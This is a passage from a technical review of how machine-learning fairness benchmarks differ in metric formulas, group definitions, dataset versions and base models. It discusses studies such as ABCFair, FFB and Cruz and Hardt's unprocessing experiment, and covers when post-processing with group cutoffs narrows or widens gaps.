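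FFB has the opposite problem. Han and colleagues define equalized odds as an equality but give no formula for the distance from it. Their results suggest that they add the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. For the unmitigated baseline on COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, they report gaps of 16.8 points for demographic parity, 20.1 for equal opportunity and 29.0 for equalized odds. If 29.0 were the larger of the two gaps, the true positive rates would differ by 20 points and the false positive rates by 29. The rate of positive predictions is a weighted average of those two rates, so it should differ by between 20 and 29 points, but it differs by only 16.8. If 29.0 is the sum, the false positive gap is about 9 points, and 16.8 falls between 9 and 20.

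This reasoning assumes that both gaps are in the same direction and that differences in base rates don't offset them, so it is good evidence but not proof. In the worked example, a sum would be 0.30, six times the signed average.

### Converting one formula into another

Some conversions are exact. With two groups, the difference d and the ratio r (smaller over larger) together reveal both rates:

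larger rate = d / (1 − r), smaller rate = larger rate − d

In the worked example, the larger rate is 0.05 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.50, and the smaller is 0.45. Han and colleagues publish both the difference and the ratio for demographic parity, so this calculation works for FFB. It works badly when the ratio r is close to 1, because a small rounding error in r then causes a large error in the rates.

To get from a difference to ABCFair's formula with two groups, we also need the overall rate and the larger group's share of the people whom the rate describes:

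ABCFair violation = d × larger group's share / overall rate

In the example, the violation is 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.475, or 0.053. If group B were nine times the size of group A, with the same approval rates, the overall rate would be 0.495 and the violation would be 0.091, but the plain difference would still be 0.05. So a change in the mix of applicants can raise or lower a method's violation relative to a fixed ABCFair limit without any change in how the model treats either group.

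Relative formulas also depend on which outcome researchers count. In the example, the ratio of true positive rates is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. For the same decisions, the ratio of false negative rates, the shares of repayers whom the bank refuses, is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The difference is 0.10 with either rate.

For equalized odds, the larger of the two gaps lies between the unsigned mean and twice that mean, so a published mean of 0.15 puts the larger gap between 0.15 and 0.30. A signed average of 0.05 shows only that the larger gap is at least 0.05. If a paper reports both the larger gap and the unsigned mean, the smaller gap is twice the mean minus the larger gap. None of this is exact for results averaged over several runs, because the average of the larger gaps can exceed the larger of the average gaps.

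Some reported values can be used to identify or rule out a formula. A negative value must come from a signed metric. An equalized odds value above 1 must be the sum of the true and false positive rate gaps, and one smaller than the equal opportunity value for the same predictions cannot be the larger of those two gaps.

### Which groups?

Defrance and colleagues distinguish three ways to set up the groups. The binary format has two groups, such as younger and older applicants. The intersectional format has one group for every combination of attributes, such as younger women and older men. The parallel format treats each attribute separately and uses the worst violation among them.

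The parallel format can miss serious disparities. Suppose the bank has equal numbers of applicants from four groups, and approves 30% of younger women, 60% of younger men, 60% of older women and 30% of older men. The approval rate is then 45% for younger applicants, older applicants, women and men. The parallel violation is zero, but under ABCFair's formula the intersectional violation is 0.33.

If both formats use the same categories, the intersectional violation is at least as large as the parallel one. For example, the approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for younger and older women, so it can't be further from the overall rate than both of them are.

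ABCFair's results show that the format can greatly change the measured violation, even when the model and its predictions are the same. On the task of predicting public health insurance, the unmitigated model's demographic parity violation, measured on its scores, is 0.046 in the binary format, 0.17 in the parallel format and 0.48 in the intersectional format. A table with one suite's binary result next to another's intersectional result could therefore show a tenfold difference not caused by the methods.

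One of ABCFair's captions seems to break the rule. For demographic parity measured on decisions, Defrance and colleagues report that the unmitigated model has a violation of 0.31 in the intersectional format and 0.50 in the parallel format. Swapping the two numbers wouldn't explain the table under the caption, where seven of the ten methods had no setting that met an intersectional limit of 0.75. At their weakest settings, many of these methods should barely change the model, so they would have met that limit easily if the unmitigated violation were either 0.31 or 0.50.

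A copying error is more likely. In ABCFair's other tables, the loosest limit is close to the unmitigated violation. Here the loosest limits are 0.50 for parallel groups and 1.00 for intersectional ones, which suggests that 0.50 is correct and that the intersectional figure should be near 1. The caption for equal opportunity also gives 0.31 as the intersectional violation, so the number may have come from there. Readers should not use the 0.31 for demographic parity until someone recomputes it.

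### More groups, larger gaps

Finer groups also produce larger gaps by chance. Suppose a test set has 800 applicants who would repay, and the model approves each with 75% probability regardless of group, so the true gap is zero. The table shows a normal approximation of the average gap between the highest and lowest observed true positive rates as we split these applicants into more groups.

| Groups | Repayers in each | Average gap from chance alone |
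| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 400 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 50 | 0.22 |

The measured gap between groups tends to be larger when there are more groups or the groups are smaller. Rates in small groups are noisier, and with more groups there are more chances for one rate to be unusually high or low. Repeating the experiment and averaging doesn't remove this bias, because a gap can't go below zero and so the errors don't cancel.

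In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that six ways of summarising differences across many groups, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance, all exaggerate the true disparity. This problem is common in fairness data because groups can be very small. In Adult, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one.

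They correct the variance because its bias has a simple formula. The expected variance of the observed rates is the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. With eight groups of 100 repayers and a true positive rate of 75%, the sampling variance is 0.75 × 0.25 / 100, or about 0.0019. Subtracting this from an observed variance of 0.0030 would leave about 0.0011.

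Putting an uncertainty interval around the result requires a second correction. Bootstrapping, the usual approach, resamples the test data many times and recomputes the metric on each sample. This resampling adds its own noise, so even the corrected variance comes out too high. The "double-corrected" estimator of Lum and colleagues removes both kinds of noise. On Adult, the usual measures showed statistically significant disparities between groups, but these were no longer significant after the double correction. That doesn't prove that the model treated the groups equally, since real differences are hard to detect in tiny groups.

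The correction applies to the variance, so it can't correct a largest gap that a suite has already published. Dropping small groups would reduce the noise, but as Lum and colleagues point out, it excludes people who may already be marginalised. In a results table, it is safest to compare largest gaps only when the suites used the same groups with similar numbers of people in each. For equal opportunity, the relevant number is the count of people in each group with a positive outcome, which can be much smaller than the group.

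Chance probably explains little of ABCFair's jump from 0.17 to 0.48, because the insurance dataset has more than 1.1 million people and Defrance and colleagues merged the smaller race categories. Chance could matter a lot for their SchoolPerformance dataset, which has 856 students.

### Scores or decisions?

The gap between two groups' average scores can differ widely from the gap in decisions based on those scores. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score above 0.5. If everyone in one group scores 0.55 and everyone in the other scores 0.45, the average scores differ by only 0.10, but the bank approves all of the first group and none of the second, so the approval rates differ by 1. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.55 instead, the average scores would differ by 0.40, but the bank would approve everyone, so the approval rates would be equal.

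No fixed factor converts a gap in scores into a gap in decisions. For FFB's baseline on Adult, by sex, the area between the two groups' score distributions is 18.4 points, slightly more than the gap in decisions. On COMPAS, also by sex, the area is 5.8 points, less than half the gap of 13.4 in decisions. For ABCFair's unmitigated model on the insurance data, the binary violation is 0.046 on scores and 0.11 on decisions. The exception is a system that draws each decision at random, with the score as the probability of approval. The two gaps then agree apart from chance, because the expected approval rate equals the average score.

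The choice between scores and decisions can also determine which method looks best. Error Parity, ABCFair's post-processing method, sets a separate cutoff for each group. When Defrance and colleagues measured demographic parity on scores, Error Parity's AUC was between 68% and 70%, compared with 81.2% for the unmitigated model. When they measured demographic parity on decisions, the method's accuracy in the binary format was 78.8% or 78.9%, about the same as the unmitigated model's 78.8%. Even under the strictest limit in the parallel format, its accuracy was 77.5%.

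The loss of AUC is probably a poor measure of the quality of the decisions. AUC depends on ranking, and a method that outputs only yes or no can't rank people who get the same answer. For such a method, AUC is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. In the worked example it would be (0.75 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.775, however good the scores behind the decisions were.

Fairret KL, an in-processing method that works on scores, shows the opposite pattern. It kept an AUC of 81.2% at every limit for demographic parity on scores. On decisions, none of its settings met the two stricter corresponding limits, 0.10 and 0.30, while Error Parity met both. On this evidence, a bank that applies a fixed cutoff should prefer Error Parity, and one whose loan officers read the scores should prefer Fairret KL.

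### Measuring a method on a notion it does not target

Suppose the bank applies a method for demographic parity to the worked example. The method raises the cutoff for group B until the bank approves 90 group B applicants instead of 100. Five of the ten newly refused applicants would have repaid.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.05 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.10 | 0.15 |
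| Equalized odds, larger gap | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Equalized odds, unsigned mean | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Equalized odds, signed average | 0.05 | 0 |

The method worked exactly as its designers intended, but it made equal opportunity worse. Whether it improved equalized odds depends on the formula used to measure it. The method appears completely successful when measured by the signed average, because that metric is equivalent to demographic parity here.

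It would be unfair to call this a bad method based on the equal opportunity row. Defrance and colleagues argue that methods are comparable only on notions they can all target. Even then, the comparison is only approximate, because some methods that target demographic parity adjust the training data or a model's internal representation, and equality there may not carry over to the output.

But a bank that has to provide equal opportunity needs the row anyway. The designers' intentions don't matter to rejected applicants, and a method designed for a different notion of fairness may still be the best one available. Testing a method on notions it wasn't designed for can also reveal side effects, such as the five repayers above who lost their loans.

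Defrance and colleagues suggest that LAFTR and Prejudice Remover, which reduced equal opportunity violations without targeting them, may address bias at a "deeper" level. A simpler possibility is that the same group has both the lower approval rate and the lower true positive rate, in which case almost anything that raises its approvals will shrink both gaps. In the worked example, group B has the higher approval rate but the lower true positive rate, so closing one gap widened the other. Testing their suggestion would require datasets where the two gaps run in opposite directions.

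## Checking that two benchmarks use the same data

Two benchmarks can use the same formula and groups and still produce different results because they ran on different data. Han and colleagues looked up the accuracy that five earlier papers reported on Adult and German Credit. The highest and lowest figures differ by 0.17 on Adult, as mentioned earlier, and by 0.09 on German Credit. Han and colleagues attribute these differences to inconsistent data preparation and splitting.

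Differences in the data are probably only part of the explanation, because the five papers also propose five different fairness methods. One of the Adult accuracy figures is about 0.68, although a model that predicts a low income for everyone would score about 0.75. Two of the three German Credit figures are about 0.69, and predicting good credit for everyone would score 0.70. Data cleaning alone is unlikely to push a model below a constant guess, so some of these methods must have reduced accuracy a lot. We can only tell how much the data contributed by comparing the datasets themselves.

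### One name, several datasets

Comparing row counts is the quickest check. *Fair Preprocessing* (Biswas and Rajan, 2021) studied how data preparation affects fairness. The table compares the row counts of its datasets with those in FFB and FairGround.

| Name | FFB | FairGround | Biswas and Rajan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 45,222 | 32,560 | 32,561 |
| Bank | 41,188 | 41,188, 45,211, 4,521 and 4,119 | 41,188 |
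| COMPAS | 6,172 | 6,172, 4,743 and 11,757 | 6,889 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1,000 (four versions) | 1,000 |

The Adult counts probably differ because the benchmarks use different parts of the dataset and handle missing values differently. Adult has a training file of 32,561 people and a test file of 16,281, or 48,842 in total. Biswas and Rajan report that 7.4% of its rows have a missing value. Removing those rows leaves about 45,200, so Han and colleagues seem to have joined the files and dropped the incomplete rows. FairGround seems to use only the training file and to keep the incomplete rows. Its count is one short, perhaps because the first row was read as column names. Losing one row does no harm, but if this explanation is right, FFB and FairGround have only about 30,000 people in common.

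Bank contains records of phone calls that a Portuguese bank made to sell long-term deposits. Its official source offers four files. One has 41,188 rows and 21 columns, another has 45,211 rows and 17 columns, and each also comes in a version about a tenth of the size.

FairGround has three COMPAS files, including one for violent reoffending. Simson and colleagues left out three other versions from the literature, one of them an unofficial copy on Kaggle, because they couldn't tell how these differed from the original. Biswas and Rajan's COMPAS dataset, with 6,889 rows, matches none of FairGround's files.

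Two datasets can have the same number of rows and still differ. All four German Credit versions in FairGround have 1,000 rows, but one is a corrected edition and the other three have 21, 25 and 65 columns. So it also helps to compare the number of columns, the share of positive outcomes and the size of each group. Han and colleagues publish all of these for FFB. Their dataset table lists gender and race as Bank's sensitive attributes, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because they report Bank's results by age.

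### Preparation steps that change the results

Biswas and Rajan measured the effects of individual steps in 37 pipelines, most of them from Kaggle. They ran each pipeline with and without a given step, tested both versions on the same people, and compared how many predictions changed in each group. One German Credit pipeline has two steps that reduce the number of columns. The demographic parity difference was 0.5 points in favour of women with both steps and 11.7 points in favour of men without them. Neither step is a fairness method, but together they changed the difference more than many fairness methods do.

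FFB and FairGround may handle missing values differently. FFB seems to drop incomplete rows from Adult, while FairGround fills in missing values by default. This choice can affect fairness. Two pipelines for predicting who survived the Titanic dropped the incomplete rows, about a fifth of the 891 passengers, and this made their predictions less fair. Two others filled in the missing values and had fairer results. However, four pipelines on one small dataset are thin evidence for a general rule.

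*Encoding.* One-hot encoding, the usual approach, gives each category its own yes/no column. Label encoding numbers the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives them an order they may not have. Biswas and Rajan found no bias from one-hot encoding, but in one German Credit pipeline label encoding shifted predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Benchmarks can also differ in which columns they treat as categories. For the census task of predicting income, FFB has 908 features after encoding and ABCFair has 11. ABCFair probably leaves codes for things like occupation as ordinary numbers, in which case its models treat occupation 4000 as greater than occupation 3000.

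One Adult pipeline grouped education levels into broad classes such as "dropout" and replaced exact ages with age bands. Both changes made the predictions less fair. Two other Adult pipelines also used hand-made features, but those features did not make the predictions less fair.

To make the outcome binary, FairGround by default separates the desirable outcome from the others. Users can instead separate the most common outcome from the rest. If most borrowers pay late, the second option would put prompt payers and defaulters in the same class.

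In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 uses of tabular datasets in 142 publications. Sixty-nine of the publications used COMPAS, which sorts defendants into six racial categories, and 59 of these give enough detail to reconstruct how the researchers handled race. Those 59 handled it in eight different ways. Thirty-eight removed some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data unchanged. Fifty-three reduced this sensitive attribute to two groups. Only the publication that kept the data unchanged had Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

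Benchmarks differ in which COMPAS defendants they keep and how they group them by race. The most common approach is to keep only African-American and Caucasian defendants. Another is to keep everyone but compare African-Americans with all others, which puts Hispanic and Caucasian defendants in the same group. A results table with a column called "COMPAS, race" may therefore mix gaps between different pairs of groups.

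FFB excludes the sensitive attribute from its models' inputs. ABCFair has a setting that includes it, which lets a model learn a different rule for each group.

### Seven versions of Bank

Simson, Fabris and Kern used Bank to test whether such choices affect which model looks best. Nine publications in their collection had used Bank in seven different ways. They differed in which file they used (two of the four appeared), the sensitive attribute (age, job or marital status), and how they divided people by age.

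Simson and colleagues trained 13 ordinary models on each of the seven versions, averaged the scores over ten random splits, and ranked the models by F1 score and by equalized odds difference. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between versions was 0.747 for the F1 rankings but only 0.04 for the equalized odds rankings. In one case, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. They repeated the experiment with the fairness methods from Friedler and colleagues' suite, and the fairness rankings were again unstable.

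The figure of 0.04 probably overstates the effect of data cleaning. Some versions have different sensitive attributes, and there is no reason to expect the model with the smallest gap by age to have the smallest gap by marital status. Chance may also have changed the fairness rankings, because close scores are easier to reorder and the models were closer together on fairness than on F1. The best and worst of the 13 models differed by 0.10 on average for equalized odds and by 0.20 for F1. A stricter test would use only versions with the same sensitive attribute and check how much the ranking changes when the same version is rerun with new splits.

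Still, applying a fairness ranking from one paper's version of the Bank dataset to another's is a big risk, and the papers often don't give enough detail to check whether the versions match. For half of the 262 prediction experiments in the collection, readers either had to guess which columns the model used or had too little information to tell. For 16%, Simson and colleagues couldn't work out what the model predicted. Of all 280 dataset uses, 39% came with code for the analysis. The main collection ends in 2021, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found much the same habits, apart from a rapid move to the census tasks.

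### Running many pipelines instead of one

Benchmark designers usually make one defensible choice at each step and report the result. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) instead ran every combination of a list of choices. This approach, called multiverse analysis, comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to know how much a finding depended on how the data was prepared.

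They used the census task of predicting public health insurance, with race as the sensitive attribute, and varied nine decisions to produce 61,440 pipelines. The decisions included which columns and racial groups to train on, whether to put age and income into bands, which of four types of model to use, how to split the data, and where to set the cutoff. The pipelines' equalized odds differences covered the whole possible range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with F1 scores (0.149).

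Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and changed only the evaluation. They compared either all racial groups with each other or white people with everyone else, included or excluded small groups, and tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles, which gave 28 ways to evaluate the same predictions. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest equalized odds differences were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when they compared all groups on the full test data, but a perfect 0 under another evaluation. A company could therefore present a discriminatory model as fair by reporting only the most flattering evaluation, a practice Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

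They also calculated what share of the variation in fairness across the 61,440 pipelines each decision explained. How they stratified the split explained the most, 37.5%. Stratifying gives the training and test sets matching shares of insured people, of each race, or of both. The cutoff explained 8.1%, and the interaction between cutoff and stratification another 31.3%. Removing race or sex from the inputs explained less than 1%, alone or in any combination.

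Stratification matters surprisingly much, perhaps because some groups are tiny. The metric uses the two most extreme of nine racial groups, and the smallest group has about one person in 10,000. If only two people in a group have insurance, its true positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so moving one person from the training set to the test set can change the score greatly. Simson and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, but this doesn't rule out the explanation. If all the pipelines in a run shared a seed, each of the four types of stratification produced a single test set in that run. These test sets would include different people from the tiny groups, so their scores would differ in every repeat. Scores probably vary much less in benchmarks without such small groups.

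Running many pipelines shows how far one method's lead over another depends on arbitrary choices. If method A beats method B in one pipeline, a reader can't tell whether A would still win with the missing values filled in or the ages grouped differently. With 500 pipelines, a benchmark could show that A wins in 480 of them, or that it wins in 260 and loses most of the time when the ages are in bands. Picking the best-scoring pipeline afterwards would lose this information.

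The list of choices also needs some thought, because selecting the 10% of people with the lowest scores is a different policy from using a cutoff of 0.5, and a difference between their results isn't arbitrary. Running only a sample of the pipelines can save computing time. A random 1%, about 600 pipelines, gave nearly the same estimates as the full set for the most important decisions, although it ranked the minor ones poorly.

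### Datasets with little disparity to reduce

Some datasets are poor tests of fairness methods however carefully researchers prepare them. Han and colleagues trained the unmitigated baseline on each of their datasets to see whether there was a stable disparity to reduce. They made 910 runs, and each result comes from ten trials with different splits and random seeds. The table shows some results in percentage points, with the standard deviation across trials after the ± sign. KDD Census is another, larger dataset for predicting income.

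| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 29.0 ± 6.7 |
| ACS income, race | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 9.7 ± 0.7 |
| German Credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | 18.0 ± 10.7 |
| Bank, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 10.7 ± 5.7 |
| KDD Census, race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 6.6 ± 5.8 |
| ACS employment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.2 |

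KDD Census and the ACS task of predicting who has moved have almost no demographic parity gap to reduce. A method that changes nothing would look excellent on either, with a tiny gap and no loss of accuracy. Averages over many datasets hide this problem, and relative scores make it worse. Han and colleagues plot each method's fairness as a multiple of the baseline's, so when the baseline gap is 0.2 points, a meaningless increase to 0.4 counts as doubling the unfairness.

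In German Credit, by contrast, the gap by age is large but unstable. A method that halved it would reduce it by about 6 points, which is also the standard deviation between trials. A single run could easily show no improvement when there is one, or show one that isn't there.

A dataset's suitability also depends on the fairness notion. ACS employment is nearly useless for testing demographic parity by sex, but good for testing equalized odds, where the gap is 10.8 points and hardly varies. Almost all of that gap must come from false positives, because the equal opportunity gap is only 0.9 points. A benchmark that drops a dataset because of one small gap may lose a good test of another notion.

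### The usual three datasets and their replacements

Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are popular partly because earlier papers used them, which makes comparison seem easy. All three have serious faults.

Adult's data are from 1994, and its income cutoff of $50,000 is arbitrary. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern cite 2021 work by Ding and colleagues showing that the cutoff strongly affects prediction accuracy for certain groups. A gap measured on Adult may therefore partly result from the choice of cutoff.

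The COMPAS data come from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, so results may not carry over to other places. The outcome is also a problem because it records arrests, which depend on policing as well as on who commits crimes.

German Credit has only 1,000 people and contains severe coding mistakes, which Ulrike Grömping corrected in a 2019 edition called South German Credit. According to Simson, Fabris and Kern, the original doesn't contain the information needed to determine each person's sex. Many researchers think one of its columns does, a mistake that is especially damaging for fairness research. Of the 22 publications in their collection that used the dataset, ten reported extracting sex or gender from it. Han and colleagues also list German Credit results by gender, and the 11.7-point gap in Biswas and Rajan's pipeline is supposedly between men and women. These results don't belong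 in a table of results by sex, because the groups they compare aren't men and women.

Ding and colleagues created the five ACS tasks to replace Adult. The tasks are a clear improvement, with newer data and far more people, but FFB's results suggest choosing among them carefully. On three of the five (employment, public health insurance and moving house), the baseline's demographic parity gap is at most 2.1 points for both sex and race. Only the income and travel time tasks have large, stable gaps. All five tasks come from the same survey, so they count as a single source.

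The new names are also imprecise. ACS income has 195,665 rows in FFB and 1,664,500 in ABCFair, so a table that combines results from the two needs to give the states and years as well as the task name.

### When the labels are biased

So far, "accuracy" has meant agreement with the recorded outcome. If the record is biased, a fairer model can have lower measured accuracy even though it predicts the true outcome more accurately.

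Imagine 100 girls and 100 boys taking an exam, which 70 of each will pass. Before the exam, teachers guess every girl's result correctly, but they wrongly expect 20 of the boys who will pass to fail. A model trained on the guesses reproduces them exactly, so it predicts a pass for 70 girls and 50 boys. To reach demographic parity, a fairness method has to change the predictions for 20 boys from "fail" to "pass". These could be the 20 boys whom the teachers misjudged, or 20 chosen at random from the 50 boys with a predicted fail.

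| Predictions | Accuracy on the guesses | Accuracy on the real results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness method | 100% | 90% |
| Method that finds the misjudged boys | 90% | 100% |
| Method that chooses boys at random | 90% | 88% |

One method removes every error and the other adds some, but a benchmark that has only the guesses would show them as equally good, each with a ten-point loss of accuracy. A fairness method improves real accuracy here only if more than half of the 20 changes are correct.

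Defrance and colleagues tested this on SchoolPerformance, the student dataset with both guessed and real results. They trained models on the guesses, used sex and parents' education as the sensitive attributes, and averaged their measurements over five random seeds with different splits. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when measured against the real results. The methods with the better trade-offs on the guesses did worse on the real results, so the standard way of comparing methods would have favoured the wrong ones.

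This result is important, but it comes from one small dataset. If a fifth of the 856 students (about 171) were in the test set, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 3.3 points in a single split. Differences between methods tested on the same students would be less noisy, and averaging over five splits reduces the noise a little further. Even so, the general finding that fairness and real accuracy rise together is more believable than the exact order of the methods.

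The conclusion also assumes that the real results are less biased than the guesses. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that some bias probably remains in the real results. A teacher's prejudice can make a grade a poor measure of what the student knows. If a student has no quiet place to study at home, the grade could be accurate but still unfair, and a model that predicts it well would repeat the unfairness. The assumption is reasonable if the question is only which labels are closer to what happened at school, because the people guessing knew only a few facts about each student.

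It is less clear how far the finding applies to other datasets, because the guesses came from people asked to make predictions, and errors in police or bank records may follow a different pattern. COMPAS could plausibly show a similar reversal, since its labels depend on police decisions, but it has no second set of labels to test this with. Defrance and colleagues believe the ACS labels are free of this kind of bias, so a drop in accuracy on the income task is more likely to be a real loss.

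## Comparing methods at the same base model and the same level of fairness

Comparing results from two benchmarks that share a dataset and a metric can still be misleading if their methods started from different base models or stopped at different levels of fairness. Suppose method A lowers a model's accuracy from 87% to 84%, method B lowers another model's accuracy from 83% to 82%, and both end with an equalized odds gap of 0.05.

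Method A has the higher final accuracy, but that could be entirely due to its better starting point. Nobody has tried either method on the other's model:

| | Applied to the 87% model | Applied to the 83% model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 84% | unknown |
| Method B | unknown | 82% |

B would be the better method on the stronger model if it reached 85% there and the worse one if it reached 83%, and the published numbers are consistent with either result.

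Method B lost less accuracy, but the loss depends on how much unfairness the method had to remove. If the 87% model started with a gap of 0.20 and the 83% model with a gap of 0.06, then A reduced the gap by 0.15 and B by 0.01. In the extreme case, a model that approves everyone has no gap, so a fairness method would not reduce its accuracy.

The level of fairness matters as well. If A had stopped at a gap of 0.10, it might have kept 86% accuracy. Many pre-processing and in-processing methods only get close to equality, while people usually run post-processing at exact equality because popular software has no intermediate setting. In a table, post-processing can then appear to lose more accuracy just because it removed more of the gap.

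### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an experiment to remove both problems. Their post-processing method sets a cutoff for each group, subject to a limit r on how far error rates may differ. For any two groups a and b, and for both outcomes y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, group b) ≤ r

With r = 0.05, neither the true positive rates nor the false positive rates of any two groups may differ by more than five percentage points. With r = 0, equalized odds holds exactly.

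Each cutoff gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate, and plotting these pairs produces the group's ROC curve. Choosing randomly between two cutoffs, with suitable probabilities, reaches any point on the line between them. Exact equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so groups with more informative scores get worse predictions than their scores allow. Allowing a violation of up to 0.05 lets the points differ slightly, so each can be closer to its group's best. A linear program usually finds the most accurate combination of points in a few seconds.

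Unprocessing is the same calculation with no limit. It takes a model that a fairness method has produced and finds the group cutoffs that make it as accurate as possible, however unfair the result. This gives every method an unconstrained counterpart, including in-processing methods, which have no separate base model. Cruz and Hardt used it as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the records, some with fairness methods and some without.
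2. Unprocess all of them on a validation set, which is another 20%.
3. Pick the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
4. Find the best group cutoffs for that one model on the validation set, for r = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to the model's own gap.
5. Compare the resulting trade-off curve with the original 1,000 models on the remaining 20%.

In the example, suppose unprocessing brings A's model back to 87% accuracy and B's to 83%. A's underlying scores are then better. If applying group cutoffs to A's scores gives 85% accuracy at a gap of 0.05, method A beat B but did worse than simple post-processing of its own scores.

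Unprocessing can recover only the information that is still in the scores. If a method removes information from useful columns before training, no choice of cutoffs will restore it. Cruz and Hardt checked two in-processing methods on the ACS income task and found that the unprocessed models had about the same accuracy and gaps as ordinary ones.

They also proved that unprocessing should barely change an ordinary model if its scores match the true frequencies in each group. The most accurate cutoff is then the same for everyone:

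cutoff = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

With equal costs this is 0.5. For a bank that loses four times as much on a default as on wrongly refusing an applicant, it is 0.8, whatever the applicant's age.

### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used four types of ordinary model: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these, where possible, with five fairness methods, which were Learning Fair Representations, Correlation Remover, Exponentiated Gradient, Grid Search Reduction and FairGBM. They trained each of the resulting 20 algorithms with 50 random settings in each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. The scenarios were the five ACS tasks with four racial groups, the same five tasks with two racial groups, and MEPS, a survey of medical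 spending.

In every scenario, adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. This was a hard test in one respect, because it compared a single model chosen beforehand with whichever of 1,000 models happened to do best on the test data. But a match is weak evidence where the intervals are wide, as they are for MEPS, which has only 49,075 people.

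The result doesn't mean that training with a fairness method is useless. In three of the five tasks with four racial groups, the most accurate model was trained with Correlation Remover or Grid Search Reduction. This may be due to chance. The most accurate model always used gradient boosting, and 250 of the 300 gradient boosting models for each task also used a fairness method, so one of those would often come first if all were about equally accurate. Computing time may also explain these wins, since Exponentiated Gradient and Grid Search Reduction took ten to a hundred times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

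The choice of groups also affected how hard the tasks were. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. With two groups, the gap was below 0.01 on the employment and moving tasks.

### Where group cutoffs may not work

The experiment is less useful to a bank that doesn't know applicants' groups when it decides, or that can't legally use different cutoffs for different groups. It does show that Exponentiated Gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs among the other methods, and that the two pre-processing methods did poorly.

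*CAFP* (2026) presents a post-processing method that needs no group labels at prediction time. It queries the model twice per person, presumably once for each value of a sensitive attribute such as age, and averages the answers. This would remove the attribute's direct effect, but not its influence through correlated columns.

The evidence is also narrow. All 11 scenarios use tabular data with race as the sensitive attribute, and ten come from one survey. The theorem favouring group cutoffs assumes nearly optimal scores, which gradient boosting probably produces on large tables but may not on small ones. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in 2017 where post-processing is not optimal, though none of the 11 scenarios showed this.

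Results may also differ on images. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested methods on seven image datasets, and no method came first on all of them. OxonFair, which adjusts a trained model's outputs, had the highest accuracy on pictures of birds. On celebrity photographs, it did worse on equalized odds than the unmitigated baseline. Tan and colleagues selected models by accuracy in each group instead of by equalized odds, so their results don't contradict Cruz and Hardt's.

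Post-processing methods also differ in how consistent their results are. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods for models trained on synthetic records, which were generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing was the most reliable stage overall, but results from calibrated equalized odds varied much more than those from the other two post-processing methods. Adding post-processing to in-processing may not help. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), the combination generally performed between the two methods used separately.

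### When post-processing widens the gap

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) seems less favourable to post-processing. Narla applied Fairlearn's group cutoffs in eight evaluations, covering areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. The table shows how the demographic parity gap changed for each model and dataset pair.

| Gap before | Pairs | Gap shrank | Gap grew |
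| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The eight evaluations use seven data sources, because one law school dataset appears twice. Counting it once changes the first row to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

The set-up probably caused the five failures in the first row. Four are on COMPAS and the ACS income data, where tiny groups determined the gap. The COMPAS test set has seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records, all four failures became improvements. For gradient boosting on the income data, the gap had appeared to rise from 0.302 to 0.373, but without those groups it fell from 0.302 to 0.078.

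In the fifth failure, the gap for a random forest trained on data about 395 students grew from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had chosen the cutoffs on the training records, which the forest had memorised, so they didn't suit new students. Choosing the cutoffs on held-out records reduced the gap to 0.007. Cruz and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing their cutoffs on validation data.

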